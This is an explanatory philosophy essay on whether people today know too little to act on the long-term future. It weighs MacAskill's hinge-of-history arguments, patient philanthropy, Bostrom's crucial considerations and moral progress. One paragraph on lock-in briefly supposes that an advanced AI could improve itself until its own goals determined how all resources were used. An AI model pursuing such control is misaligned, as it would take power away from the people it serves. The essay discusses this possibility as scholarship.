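# Do we know too little to act now on the long-term future?

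## What does it mean to act early on the long-term future?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our acts on the very distant future are a major part, or even the main part, of what matters about them. The usual case for it starts from the number of people who could live in the future. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years. Even if only a billion people lived in each century, about a tenth of the present level, there would be ten thousand trillion future people. If an act today can change how those people live, or whether they exist at all, that effect could outweigh everything else the act does.

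Someone with money or working years to give to the distant future can use them now or pass them on to people who will live later and will probably know more. Here, an early actor is a person or group trying to influence the long-term future when successors could do so with more knowledge. Some philosophers think that early actors should mostly hold back because they know less, and value less wisely, than their successors will. This is the epistemic immaturity objection. Someone can press this objection and still be a longtermist, as MacAskill is. A person may accept everything above about the size of the future and conclude that we live too early to do much to improve it directly.

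### Direct work and investment

Direct work means using money or labour now to change the long-term future. The alternative is investment, which includes saving money to use later. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of people with the same impartial aims as investment, since they too can act later.

Writers in this debate compare the two by expected value, the average of a choice's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the best use of a unit of resources today is worth 1. Some later person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of finding nothing better than 0.5. Handing the unit on then has an expected value of 1.25, so it is better than using the unit now. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and using the unit now is better. MacAskill, who gives this example, admits that it treats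 later people rather coldly, as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes".

The person deciding today must use her own probabilities in such a sum, because she does not know what her successors will believe. She can only estimate how well they would choose, much as a patient without medical training can judge that a doctor would choose better without knowing what the doctor would prescribe.

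### The hinge of history

The obvious reason not to wait is that the present may be special. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that if we act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and may go on to settle the galaxy. He had made a similar claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but MacAskill notes that Parfit didn't argue for it in either book.

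Two broader views of history would support him. One holds that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, engineered pathogens may add to that power, and the danger will fall once people become wise enough to handle it or have spread to other planets. MacAskill attaches two conditions. First, the risk of extinction has to be higher now than it will be later. If it stayed high for ever, humanity would probably have no long future to protect, and reducing the risk now would be much less valuable. Second, people today must be able to reduce the danger, or they would have no reason to spend money on it.

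The other view concerns lock-in, a state in which some values, institutions or rulers become very hard or impossible to displace. On this view, we are approaching a technology that will let the people alive at the time, or whatever agents hold power, maintain their values indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with the idea, expect that technology to be artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Such a system might improve itself until its own goals, or those of whoever controlled it, determined how everything within reach was used. If lock-in were approaching, that would be a reason to act soon, because people who came after it could change little.

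### Influentialness

The phrase "most important time" is too vague to guide a decision about money. MacAskill replaces it with "influentialness", which he defines as the expected good from spending one unit of resources on direct work at a particular time, given what people know then. In an earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he defined it by comparison, calling one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources for direct work to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

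The restriction to direct spending matters because, if investments reliably compound, an earlier generation can always invest its money and hand a larger sum to whichever later generation has the best opportunities. Without the restriction, earlier people would come out ahead almost automatically, and the comparison would no longer help anyone choose between spending and investing.

Knowledge is the part of the definition that matters most for the objection. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but was in no position to know it. The hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time but was not influential, because he could not have turned resources into expected good. Conversely, people in a later century might have worse opportunities than ours and still be more influential, because they understand the opportunities they have.

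Two people can agree about every danger and opportunity of the present century and still disagree about whether it is the hinge of history, because one of them thinks we know less. MacAskill conceded in his 2019 essay that he was combining how pivotal a moment is with how much anyone can do about it. It is better to separate the two when testing the objection that we know too little to act now.

### Three grounds for patience

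The case for waiting has three parts: investments earn returns, our own time is unlikely to be the best one for acting, and knowledge grows. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discuss all three with the economist Philip Trammell in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*. People often conflate these reasons, although each could hold if the other two failed.

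A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to about 17,000 times its original size in 200 years. The world economy would grow too, so MacAskill also gives a figure for the fund's share of it. If returns run one percentage point above economic growth, that share grows about sevenfold over the same period. The larger figure may be the better guide for buying medicines, but the share is what matters for political influence, because the fund would be competing with other people's money.

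In the interview, Trammell says returns exceed growth because people are impatient. Most people give less weight to their own later pleasures and pains than to present ones, and even less to those of their descendants, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A giver who does not mind waiting still receives that payment. Trammell illustrates this impatience with land prices. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so everything after the first century accounts for only about 10% of the price.

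However, more money does not always do proportionally more good. In Trammell's basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the expected good a philanthropist does at a given time depends on the resources she uses, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time, which MacAskill identifies with influentialness. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) represents diminishing returns with a standard function in which one number, γ, sets how fast returns diminish. When γ is 1, the good done rises with the logarithm of spending, so every doubling adds the same amount. Growth of 17,000 times is about fourteen doublings, so for someone who funds a whole project alone, the gain is far smaller than the headline figure suggests. For a small giver among many, returns depend on total spending on the project, and her own contribution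 hardly changes them.

The same mathematics gives a rule for how fast to spend. With γ at 1, a lone spender who discounts next year's good by 2% relative to this year's does best to spend 2% of the remaining fund each year. If he does not discount the future, no best schedule exists. MacAskill notes that the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in is above zero for everyone and enters the model as a discount of this kind, so the case without a discount is not an argument for never spending. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, still concluded that on standard assumptions patient givers should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

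That conclusion depends on its assumptions. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* argues that long-term investing has an advantage over prompt giving only if returns on capital stay above economic growth. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* favours waiting, but acknowledges that we have no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster) changes over time, which is the estimate longtermists would most like to have. If that cost rises faster than the fund grows, the 17,000 figure does not show that waiting is better.

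The low odds that our time is the most influential are a separate matter. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, MacAskill puts our chance of belonging to the top million for influence, before we look at any evidence, at one in a million trillion. He doubts that informal arguments about extinction or lock-in could raise that number very far. Commenting on the 2019 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that the starting probability should decline over time, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out any later one. Counting by lives lived instead of by centuries, he put the chance for the coming century at about 5% or 2.5%. MacAskill answered that whatever makes early people more likely to be influential should count as evidence, not as part of the starting probability. Ord himself calls choosing starting probabilities of this kind "a bit of an art", so a proof is unlikely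 to settle the disagreement.

The epistemic immaturity objection rests on the growth of knowledge and does not need the other two grounds. Even if investments earned nothing and this century offered the best opportunities in history, an early actor who was likely to misuse those opportunities might still do better to leave her resources to someone who would not. Replies about stock market returns or the arithmetic of a trillion trillion people therefore do not answer the objection.

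### The choice in one formula

It helps to have the quantities in one place. The following formula is a simplification made for the present discussion, and none of the authors above uses it. The value of acting at a given date, per unit of resources held today, is

S × G × L × [p − (1 − p)h]

S is the chance that, at that date, the opportunity is still open and the resources are still in the intended hands. G is the factor by which the resources have grown by then. For someone who acts today, S and G both equal 1. L is leverage, the amount of good one unit of resources does if it goes to the right thing. p is the chance of choosing rightly, so 1 − p is the chance of choosing wrongly. The harm ratio, h, is the harm done by a mistaken act divided by the good done by a correct one. If h is 0, a mistake only wastes the resources, and if h is 1, it does as much harm as a correct act does good.

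Influentialness is leverage (L), which reflects the opportunities of the time, multiplied by the bracket, which reflects people's knowledge. The formula omits Trammell's diminishing returns, which is fair for a small giver among many but not for a very large one. It also represents every way of going wrong, from a false forecast to a bad set of values, with one probability and one ratio.

In another of MacAskill's examples, you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, and a later person has an 80% chance. He assumes that a wrong choice is worth nothing, so h is 0 and the two brackets are 0.6 and 0.8. Other things equal, passing the unit on is better by a third, and you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to do it. If mistakes instead did as much harm as successes do good, h would be 1 and the brackets would be 0.2 and 0.6. The later person's bracket would then be three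 times yours, although neither person's chance of being right would have changed.

In these terms, the objection is that p is low today but will rise as people learn, and that h is large enough that a well-meant mistake could do real damage to the future as well as waste the money.

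## Why expect later generations to know better?

The objection works only if p, the chance of choosing rightly, will be higher later than it is today. The main evidence for that is historical. Someone who wanted to improve the distant future in 1600 knew so little that she would have done better to leave her money to us, and people in 2400 may well think the same about us. MacAskill calls this the inductive argument. In the version published in 2022 it has two premises and a conclusion:

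1. Comparable people have become more influential over time, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will keep growing.
3. So the future people to whom we can pass resources will be more influential than we are.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* gives a looser version of this argument. If influentialness had fallen steadily through history, that would be a good reason to act now. If it has risen, we have some reason to expect more influential times ahead, and a stronger reason if we know what caused the rise and expect the cause to persist. Premise 2 is meant to meet that condition.

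The argument does not require anyone to settle how likely it was, before any evidence, that we would live at a special time. This is an advantage, because the starting probability in the last section depends heavily on its assumptions. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion assumes a vast future population. People who believe in the hinge of history usually doubt that assumption, since they think humanity may soon die out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Then the chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least a tenth of one in 7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is roughly thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure.

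### The view from 1600

MacAskill's main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who had few opportunities to affect the long-run future. Nobody then knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano might wipe out humanity, and nobody could have done anything about it. The one possible exception he allows is that she might have shaped the values of her time, perhaps through a religious institution, and those values might have lasted.

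Her picture of the world was also badly wrong. Educated people then believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium, that piles of straw produced mice, and that a murdered body would bleed when the murderer came near. They had no modern physics, biology or social science. They could not have known how vast the future might be or reasonably guessed how to improve it. According to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, people before the 17th century did not even have the concept of expected value, so she could not have set up the comparison between spending and waiting.

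Much of this ignorance, such as false beliefs about werewolves or where mice come from, would have made little or no difference to what someone did with a fortune meant for the distant future. The comparison is persuasive because of a few kinds of ignorance that would have mattered a great deal, such as having no idea how long that future might be.

In the 2022 version, MacAskill gives most weight to her moral beliefs, such as her acceptance of slavery and torture. In 2019 he called it contentious whether our values are improving and put more emphasis on other kinds of knowledge. The later version therefore depends more on moral progress.

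### 1920 and 1970

MacAskill admits that our advantage over more recent generations is smaller. People in the 20th century could have known that new technology might threaten humanity's survival, and pioneers of computer science such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good identified possible risks from artificial intelligence. He still thinks we are much better placed than people were then.

His examples are mostly discoveries. Scientists didn't develop the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, until the 1980s. They reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, became clearly successful only in the 2010s, and before then people had less idea what technical AI safety work should look like. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence,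 became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other charitable aims without that work.

These discoveries would have affected a donor's decisions in different ways. A philanthropist in 1970 already had reason to prevent a nuclear war. The theory of nuclear winter would have raised her estimate of the stakes, but she might have spent her money the same way. Population ethics could have changed which cause she chose. Even if she had understood the danger from AI, there was little she could have funded in 1970 to reduce it, so much of the change since then has been in L, the value of the opportunities, rather than in p.

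MacAskill also tests the argument on charity for one's own contemporaries, a case that looks less favourable to him because the world has become much richer. He thinks the best opportunities to help living people have nonetheless improved. In the 1920s nobody could provide cheap life-saving medicines to the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. By the 1970s it did, and some opportunities were enormous, including smallpox eradication. But he doubts that donors at the time could have identified these in advance, given how many aid projects had failed. That may be true of donors in general, although the people who ran the smallpox campaign evidently did identify it.

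### What we still do not know

Premise 2 is that the growth will continue. MacAskill expects people in later centuries to have better education and nutrition, more powerful computers and AI to help them think, and perhaps technologies that enhance their minds directly. They will also inherit whatever people discover in the meantime, including about how to use resources to make the world better.

He can also name things later generations might find out. We do not know how synthetic biology and AI will develop. We have a poor idea of how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one, and we know little about how to forecast more than a few years ahead. On the moral side, we have no good theory of how to value a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, and no convincing way to handle the possibility of infinite value. There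 has been little work on how good it would be, on the whole, for human civilisation to continue. We also do not understand well how to make decisions when we are unsure which moral theory is right.

Some of these questions are very new. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* dates the first serious discussion of infinite value in moral philosophy to the early 1990s, and the first modern discussion of moral uncertainty to 2000. It would be surprising if the first people to study such young subjects had already found the main results. MacAskill adds that if we are mistaken enough about morality, even our best-intended efforts might be doing harm. In the formula, the harm ratio h would then be well above zero.

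The most important gaps in our knowledge may be ones that nobody has noticed. MacAskill expects us to come across new crucial considerations, as serious as population ethics or the risk from AI. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once noticed, would overturn someone's priorities rather than just adjust them. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explains the term with a story about a hiker who has a map and a compass. She is working out her exact bearing and how much water she can pour away to lighten her load when she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. All her adjustments relied on the needle, so they are now worthless.

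Such considerations can come in a series, each reversing the verdict of the one before. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder and uses voting as an example. The first step is that you should vote because you want the better candidate to win. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so you should spend the time on something else. Then again, the result affects millions of lives, so even a one in several million chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile. However, your vote matters only if the election is close, and in a close election about half the voters choose the worse candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters' judgement is almost worthless. You might reply that your own judgement is better than average, but nearly everyone believes that about themselves. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the ladder ends where he stopped.

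His other example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring great benefits in medicine and clean energy, but terrorists might use it to make weapons. If responsible people refuse to develop it, irresponsible people will. Yet if the responsible people are already ahead, more funding only leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. But perhaps serious preparation will start only when a large project does, and an early project would take longer to finish, so funding it now would allow more time to prepare. These considerations change the verdict four times, and he adds others that change it twice more.

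Bostrom suggests several reasons why people who think about the very long term run into these reversals so often. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have had plenty of feedback on what works, but nobody has had feedback on attempts to improve the next billion years. The goal itself may also be unclear, especially if the universe might be infinite. People may have acquired new tools for thinking about such questions and not yet finished using them. Finally, we may be fairly close to a pivotal point in history, near enough to begin to see what matters but too far away to see what to do about it. If so, our confusion would be a sign that the important time is near, and we could miss it by waiting too long.

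Ladders also complicate the idea that later people will know better. Someone one step further up has considered something new, but if the next step would reverse her conclusion again, she may be further from the right answer than the person below her. In the voting ladder, for example, the first and third steps lead to the same conclusion, and the second leads to the opposite one.

A simple model, which is not Bostrom's, makes the point more exact. Let q be the chance that no further reversals remain. If some do remain, suppose their number is equally likely to be odd, which makes the present verdict wrong, or even, which makes it right. Then p, the chance that the verdict is right, equals q + (1 − q)/2. If q is 10% today and will be 30% for our successors, p rises from 55% to 65%. When mistakes only waste resources, our successors do about 18% more good with each unit. When mistakes do as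 much harm as successes do good, the bracket in the formula equals q, and our successors do three times as much good. Under these assumptions, learning makes people better givers only if it raises q, however many new arguments it produces.

Bostrom advises people to avoid hasty actions, especially irrevocable ones, but he does not conclude that they should simply wait. He also advises them to put more effort into finding the considerations they are missing, and to change their estimates less than a new argument seems to justify, since another may follow.

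### What else has to be true

Even if later generations will know better, that is a reason to wait only if the particular people who are supposed to act receive the resources, share the giver's aims or have aims she would accept, and use the resources well. A knowledgeable trustee can still be lazy or corrupt. The opportunity must also still exist when they are ready to take it.

MacAskill's conclusion partly covers this, because it concerns only those future people "who we can pass resources on to". His historical evidence, however, is about what people in general came to know. The scientific revolution made educated Europeans better informed, but it did nothing to ensure that money set aside in 1600 would reach someone in 2000 who shared the giver's aims. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* points out that if future people do not share our values, we may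 do better to spend our resources now than to pass them on.

The plan works only if all four conditions hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. If the resources did not grow in the meantime, the successors would then have to do almost two and a half times as much good per unit as we could, just to make up for the cases in which the plan failed.

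### Would one wait for ever?

If later generations always know more, each one seems to have a reason to pass its money on instead of spending it. MacAskill gives two replies. First, our understanding will inevitably improve more slowly, and the slowdown may have begun fifty years ago. Once learning levels off, people may well want to spend large sums at especially pivotal moments. Second, every generation that passes leaves less of the future to influence, so at some point waiting will lose more than it gains.

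The chances of being right that he uses elsewhere, 60% for us and 80% for a later person, can illustrate this. Suppose each further generation halves the remaining chance of error, giving 90% and then 95%. Suppose also that each handover reduces the expected value by a tenth, through fraud, drift or disaster, and that mistakes do no harm. Spending now is worth 0.60, waiting one generation 0.72, waiting two 0.73, and waiting three 0.69. Waiting two generations is therefore best, though the second adds hardly anything. If each handover reduces the expected value by a quarter, waiting one generation gains nothing and waiting longer is worse than spending now.

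So the argument does not have to lead to endless delay, but the two replies are not equally strong. MacAskill says elsewhere in the same chapter that a delay of a few centuries would forfeit only a tiny proportion of a future that might last billions of years. The shrinking of the future is therefore not a sufficient reason to stop waiting until a very long time has passed. The case for stopping sooner has to rest on slower learning and the risks of handing resources on. Slower learning also weakens premise 2. If our understanding has been improving more slowly since about 1970, the next four centuries may bring a much smaller gain than the last four did, and the example of 1600 would make waiting look better than it is.

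Someone also has to recognize when it is time to act, which is hard in practice. A trustee in 2200 will still be able to list large gaps in her knowledge, and she may not be able to tell a temporary lull in discovery from the end of it.

### Is there really a trend?

Mogensen doubts that MacAskill's history shows a trend. Each of MacAskill's comparisons is between the present and an earlier year (1600, 1920 or 1970). He says little to show that people in 1920 were more influential than people in 1600, or that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. If the comparisons succeed, they show that we are unusually influential by past standards, which a single jump in influence would explain as well as a steady rise.

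This result is also surprising by MacAskill's own standards. He sets starting probabilities by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so Mogensen calculates that the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. If such low odds should make us suspicious of the claim that no future time will matter more than ours, they should also make us somewhat suspicious of the claim that no past time mattered more.

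Knowledge is easy to compare across part of this history, since an educated person in 1920 knew more science than one in 1600. Opportunities are harder to put in order. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists past times that might have been pivotal, including the age when the major world religions took shape, the drafting of the American constitution and the Second World War, but the opportunities at these times do not steadily increase. MacAskill thinks that people at most of those times understood too little to use their opportunities, so the trend, if there is one, comes almost entirely from knowledge.

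Part of the recent rise in influence also comes from new dangers, which gave people something to prevent, and this source cannot keep growing for long. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have only a 16% chance of getting through the next ten. A very long future therefore requires the risk to fall almost to zero, as the time of perils view assumes it will, and after that there will be little risk left to reduce.

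The induction could therefore hold for the next few decades but not for the next few centuries. Someone who accepted it for the shorter period might train people and build up funds to deal with a danger she expected in thirty years. The evidence that influence has been rising supports that plan much better than it supports saving for unknown purposes a thousand years away.

### What people could do and what they would do

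Mogensen finds it odd to call later people more influential, since people in 1600 affected everything that came after them, including us, and we cannot affect them. The claim makes sense only because MacAskill's technical definition of "influential" leaves out investment, which may include whatever earlier people achieved by shaping their successors' abilities and goals.

The technical meaning also has problems. Influentialness is an expected value, so it depends on whose probabilities we use, and MacAskill explicitly says to use our own. Suppose a physician in 1600 is deciding whether to wash his hands before a delivery. By our probabilities, washing them has high expected value, and his ignorance only prevents him from seeing that value without lowering it. His ignorance would count if we used his probabilities, but that would go against MacAskill's instruction.

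Moral ignorance raises a similar difficulty. As Mogensen observes, a man who thinks slavery is natural can do just as much good as an otherwise similar man who does not. The first man is less likely to choose to do it. Yet MacAskill insists that influentialness depends on how much good a person can do, not on how much he does.

Mogensen considers fixing both problems by measuring a person's influence as the good he would have done if he had tried to do the most good. We use his factual and moral beliefs to work out what he would have chosen, and our own to judge how good that choice would have been. The physician, trying his best, would have left his hands unwashed, which we can see was a poor choice. On this measure, ignorance lowers a person's influence, as the inductive argument requires.

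The formula in the last section already works like this, because it separates leverage from the chance of choosing rightly. The repair is slightly awkward, because we have to imagine people in the past trying to do the most good through direct work alone, which is a strange aim. Mogensen does not think this defeats the repair. His more serious objections concern the line between direct work and investment.

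### Spending and investing

MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment. But he treats the chance to shape lasting values as a possible exception to the claim that people in 1600 had poor opportunities, which suggests that shaping values is direct work. These positions are compatible, since one can persuade people to give up judicial torture without making them impartial altruists. Mogensen still wonders why anyone would draw the line between investment and direct work there. He also asks about spending money rather than time on recruiting altruists, and about making existing altruists more powerful without adding to their number.

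Founding a school or a church may have been the best thing that someone in 1600 could do for the distant future. If we class it as investment, we leave out that opportunity, and the supposed later rise in influence looks steeper.

Mogensen points out that longtermists cannot use the natural definition of investment here, which is giving up some immediate benefit to achieve a good result in the distant future. Nearly everything they want to do is for the sake of the distant future, so nearly all of it would count as investment. Nobody would then need an argument about history to show that longtermists should invest.

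Even with a clear line between the two, the inductive argument covers only half of the choice. MacAskill's history is about the return to spending, but a person deciding what to do with her money needs to know how spending it compares with investing it. Suppose that a unit spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1920 and 20 today, and that investing it would have done as much good at each date. The return to spending has risen twentyfold, but the two options are still equally good, so their history gives no reason to wait. This is the most important of Mogensen's criticisms, because MacAskill chose his definition to help people decide between giving now and giving later.

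There is a partial answer. The value of investing today comes mostly from what someone will do with the resources later. Suppose the return to spending rises by a fifth over the next generation and the resources we pass on don't shrink. Investing for one generation is then worth at least a fifth more than spending today. If the return keeps rising at that rate, the two options stay equal only if each handover loses about a sixth of the resources on average, even after growth (S × G of about 0.83 in the formula).

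A rising return to spending favours waiting if the return keeps rising and the resources do not lose more than they gain during the wait. The comparison with 1600 cannot establish the second condition, because it shows that we know more than people did then, but not how much of what they tried to leave us would have reached us.

### How well can anyone forecast decades ahead?

To know better, later generations would have to predict better, because good values and sound science are of little use to people who cannot tell what their actions will lead to. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts for ten or more years ahead had been. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had to rely on such forecasts. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another, but concluded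 that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they would have to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to compare with the true figure. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time judged well, at 50% confidence, or was overconfident at 90%. Others may have looked good by predicting things that were almost certain to happen. Forecasters also had little reason to take care, since Muehlhauser found no sign that they had ever gone back to check even the best-known forecasting exercises.

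The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his Expert Political Judgment project. He asked experts to predict what would happen over periods of one to 25 years. One question was whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of a country's expenditure over the next ten years. Every question had a fixed set of possible answers, so he could compare the experts' predictions with random guessing.

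When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones, so the long-term accuracy he reported was mostly accuracy over three to five years. People often cite the project to show that the accuracy of expert predictions declines toward chance by five years out. Muehlhauser agrees that accuracy declines, but found the difference between short-term and long-term accuracy smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project provides even less evidence about long-term accuracy, because most of its forecasts covered only one to six months. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range forecasts in 2023, but even 25 years is short compared with planning across centuries.

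This record is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about the next century, and so to think that p is low today, but it gives much less reason to think that p will rise. Growth in social science makes improvement plausible, but nobody has yet shown that people forecast decades ahead better now than in 1970, so there is no measured improvement to project forward. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* treats our ability to predict the long-run effects of our actions as clearly improving, but also describes the study of reliable long-term forecasting as almost nonexistent.

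Later people might have an advantage even if forecasting never improved, because they would be closer to the events. If accuracy falls with distance, a danger ten years away is easier to judge than one a century away. How much this helps depends on the pace of change. MacAskill notes that long-term plans are easier to make in a stable world and may be impossible when technology is changing fast. Later generations could plan better than we can with no more skill if their century is calmer, but if change is faster, they might be able to predict less than we can despite knowing far more.

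Waiting also requires forecasts. A donor who leaves money in a fund for two hundred years is betting that the fund will survive, that its trustees will remain loyal to her aims, and that they will recognise a good opportunity. Forecasters have no tested record over periods anywhere near that long, so ignorance about the distant future is a problem for her plan as well as for spending the money today.

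## Are later people's values better, and by whose standard?

Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by arguing that non-religious ethics was "at a very early stage". Belief in God had kept people from reasoning freely about ethics, he wrote, and open disbelief by a majority was still recent. Nobody could yet tell whether people who study ethics would one day agree, as mathematicians do, so it was "not irrational to have high hopes".

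MacAskill shares the hope that ethics will progress but thinks it conflicts with Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history. The moral half of the epistemic immaturity objection is that, if ethics is so young, our successors may improve on our values as much as we have improved on those of 1600. MacAskill counts our better values as our greatest advantage over people in 1600.

Whether later people have better values is harder to test than whether they know more facts. Suppose astronomers in 2200 predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth on a certain day. Everyone can wait and see whether it does. But if people in 2200 think we were wrong to eat animals or to want a large population, we need some standard for deciding whether they have learned something or only changed their minds.

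### Are we doing something terrible now?

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of some great wrong it has not noticed. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), has a huge number of victims, and involves much of society. The catastrophe of slavery, for example, involved even Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

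Williams's first argument is an induction. People can do terrible things while sincerely believing they are right, and Williams finds it hard to believe that all the crusaders, inquisitors and empire-builders who talked of justice and honour were pretending. Nearly every society we know of has had blind spots of this kind, so we probably have them too. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, yet they still kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we can see how far we have come but not how far there is to go. Some generation might be the first to get everything right, but Williams thinks its parents would most likely have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first.

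The second argument is that we could go wrong in many ways. We may be mistaken, for example, about which beings matter, how harshly to punish, or what we owe to the poor or to future people. Suppose you are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that our practice is not a catastrophe. The chance that you are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves about a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

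Williams thinks this is too generous to us. His full list would be longer, and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. A country cannot, for example, punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance of having avoided every one would be only 25%. But mistakes can also share a source. Someone who wrongly believes that only human beings matter will be wrong about both pigs and chickens. The more our possible errors share a single source, the better our chance of having made none.

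Even if we accept the 46%, we can't use it as p, the early actor's chance of choosing rightly, because some moral errors would affect her choice much more than others. Williams's list includes the possibility that divorce is a grave breach of promise. A donor who pays for asteroid searches could be wrong about that without wasting any of her money. It would matter much more if she were wrong that it is good when happy people come into existence, because most of the value she hopes to protect is in the lives of people not yet born.

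Williams's induction does not show that p will rise, either. If nearly every society has had blind spots, our successors will probably have them too, and waiting helps only if theirs are fewer or less serious. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) fills this gap with an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. Williams relies on something similar when he calls the end of human sacrifice genuine progress, and he says he is writing for people who believe in moral facts.

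He wants society to put as much effort into finding its mistakes as it would into a war, rather than simply wait for wiser people. He also wants it to save money for correcting those mistakes, since it may have to compensate victims or retrain whole industries. He adds that some of these measures could turn out to be wrongs that later people have to undo.

### The Victorian donor

Whether later people's values are better depends on what "better" means, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Subjectivists of the simplest kind hold that one outcome is better than another, for you, if and only if you prefer it. More sophisticated subjectivists say it depends on what you would prefer after thinking the matter through under ideal conditions.

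In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill shows why this matters by asking what the Victorians should have done. They had little idea how to improve the distant future, even by their own standards. People today could have spent the Victorians' money more skilfully, but for purposes many Victorians would have hated. A Victorian moral realist could leave the money to later generations because they might have discovered something about right and wrong. A simple subjectivist would see them only as skilled people working for the wrong ends, so he would have reason to act at once, however clumsily, or to save the money in a foundation that made grants according to Victorian values.

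To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Victorian has a 60% chance of getting the facts right and his heirs have a 90% chance. We find p by multiplying that chance by the chance that the person's aims are right by the standard in use. A realist might give his own aims a 50% chance of being right and his heirs' aims 80%. The simple subjectivist's standard makes his own aims right by definition, and we can give his heirs' aims 50%. For the subjectivist who defers to reflection, suppose the chances are 70% for his present aims and 60% for his heirs'. The table gives p for each way of using the money, assuming for now that the foundation's trustees are perfectly loyal.

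| Standard of "better" | Spend now | Leave to heirs with a free hand | Bind a foundation to Victorian values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| His present preferences | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| His preferences after reflection | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In every row, some form of waiting is better than spending now because the heirs and the trustees know more facts, so waiting can be justified without the moral half of the objection. That half is needed to justify letting later people choose their own aims, because the heirs do better than the bound foundation only if their aims are more likely than the Victorian's to be right by the chosen standard.

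If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the realist's spending now has an expected value of −0.4 per unit, which is worse than never spending the money at all. A simple subjectivist who spends now still expects to do some good, because he can be wrong only about the facts.

No real foundation would be as loyal as the one in the table. Trustees read the founder's instructions with the assumptions of their own century. This is one form of value drift, the change over time in the aims of a person, an institution or a society. If each of five successive boards has a 90% chance of following the founder's aims, the chance that all five do is about 59%. If a board that abandons his aims does nothing he would value, the simple subjectivist's 0.90 falls to about 0.53, below the 0.60 he gets by spending now.

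A subjectivist who defers to what he would conclude on reflection has the hardest decision, because he has to ask why his heirs would disagree with him. If they gave up his views on empire after learning more about colonial rule, he might have done the same in their place. But if they did so because fashions changed, their disagreement is no evidence of what he would have concluded. If the chance that they would reach the same view he would on reflection rose from 60% to 80%, that would be enough to make leaving them free to decide the best choice.

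MacAskill advises passing resources to people who would use them better "by our own lights". This is good advice on any of the three standards, but the decisions it leads to depend on the standard. A realist believes he may be wrong about what matters, while a simple subjectivist can't be wrong about that, at least not about what he wants now.

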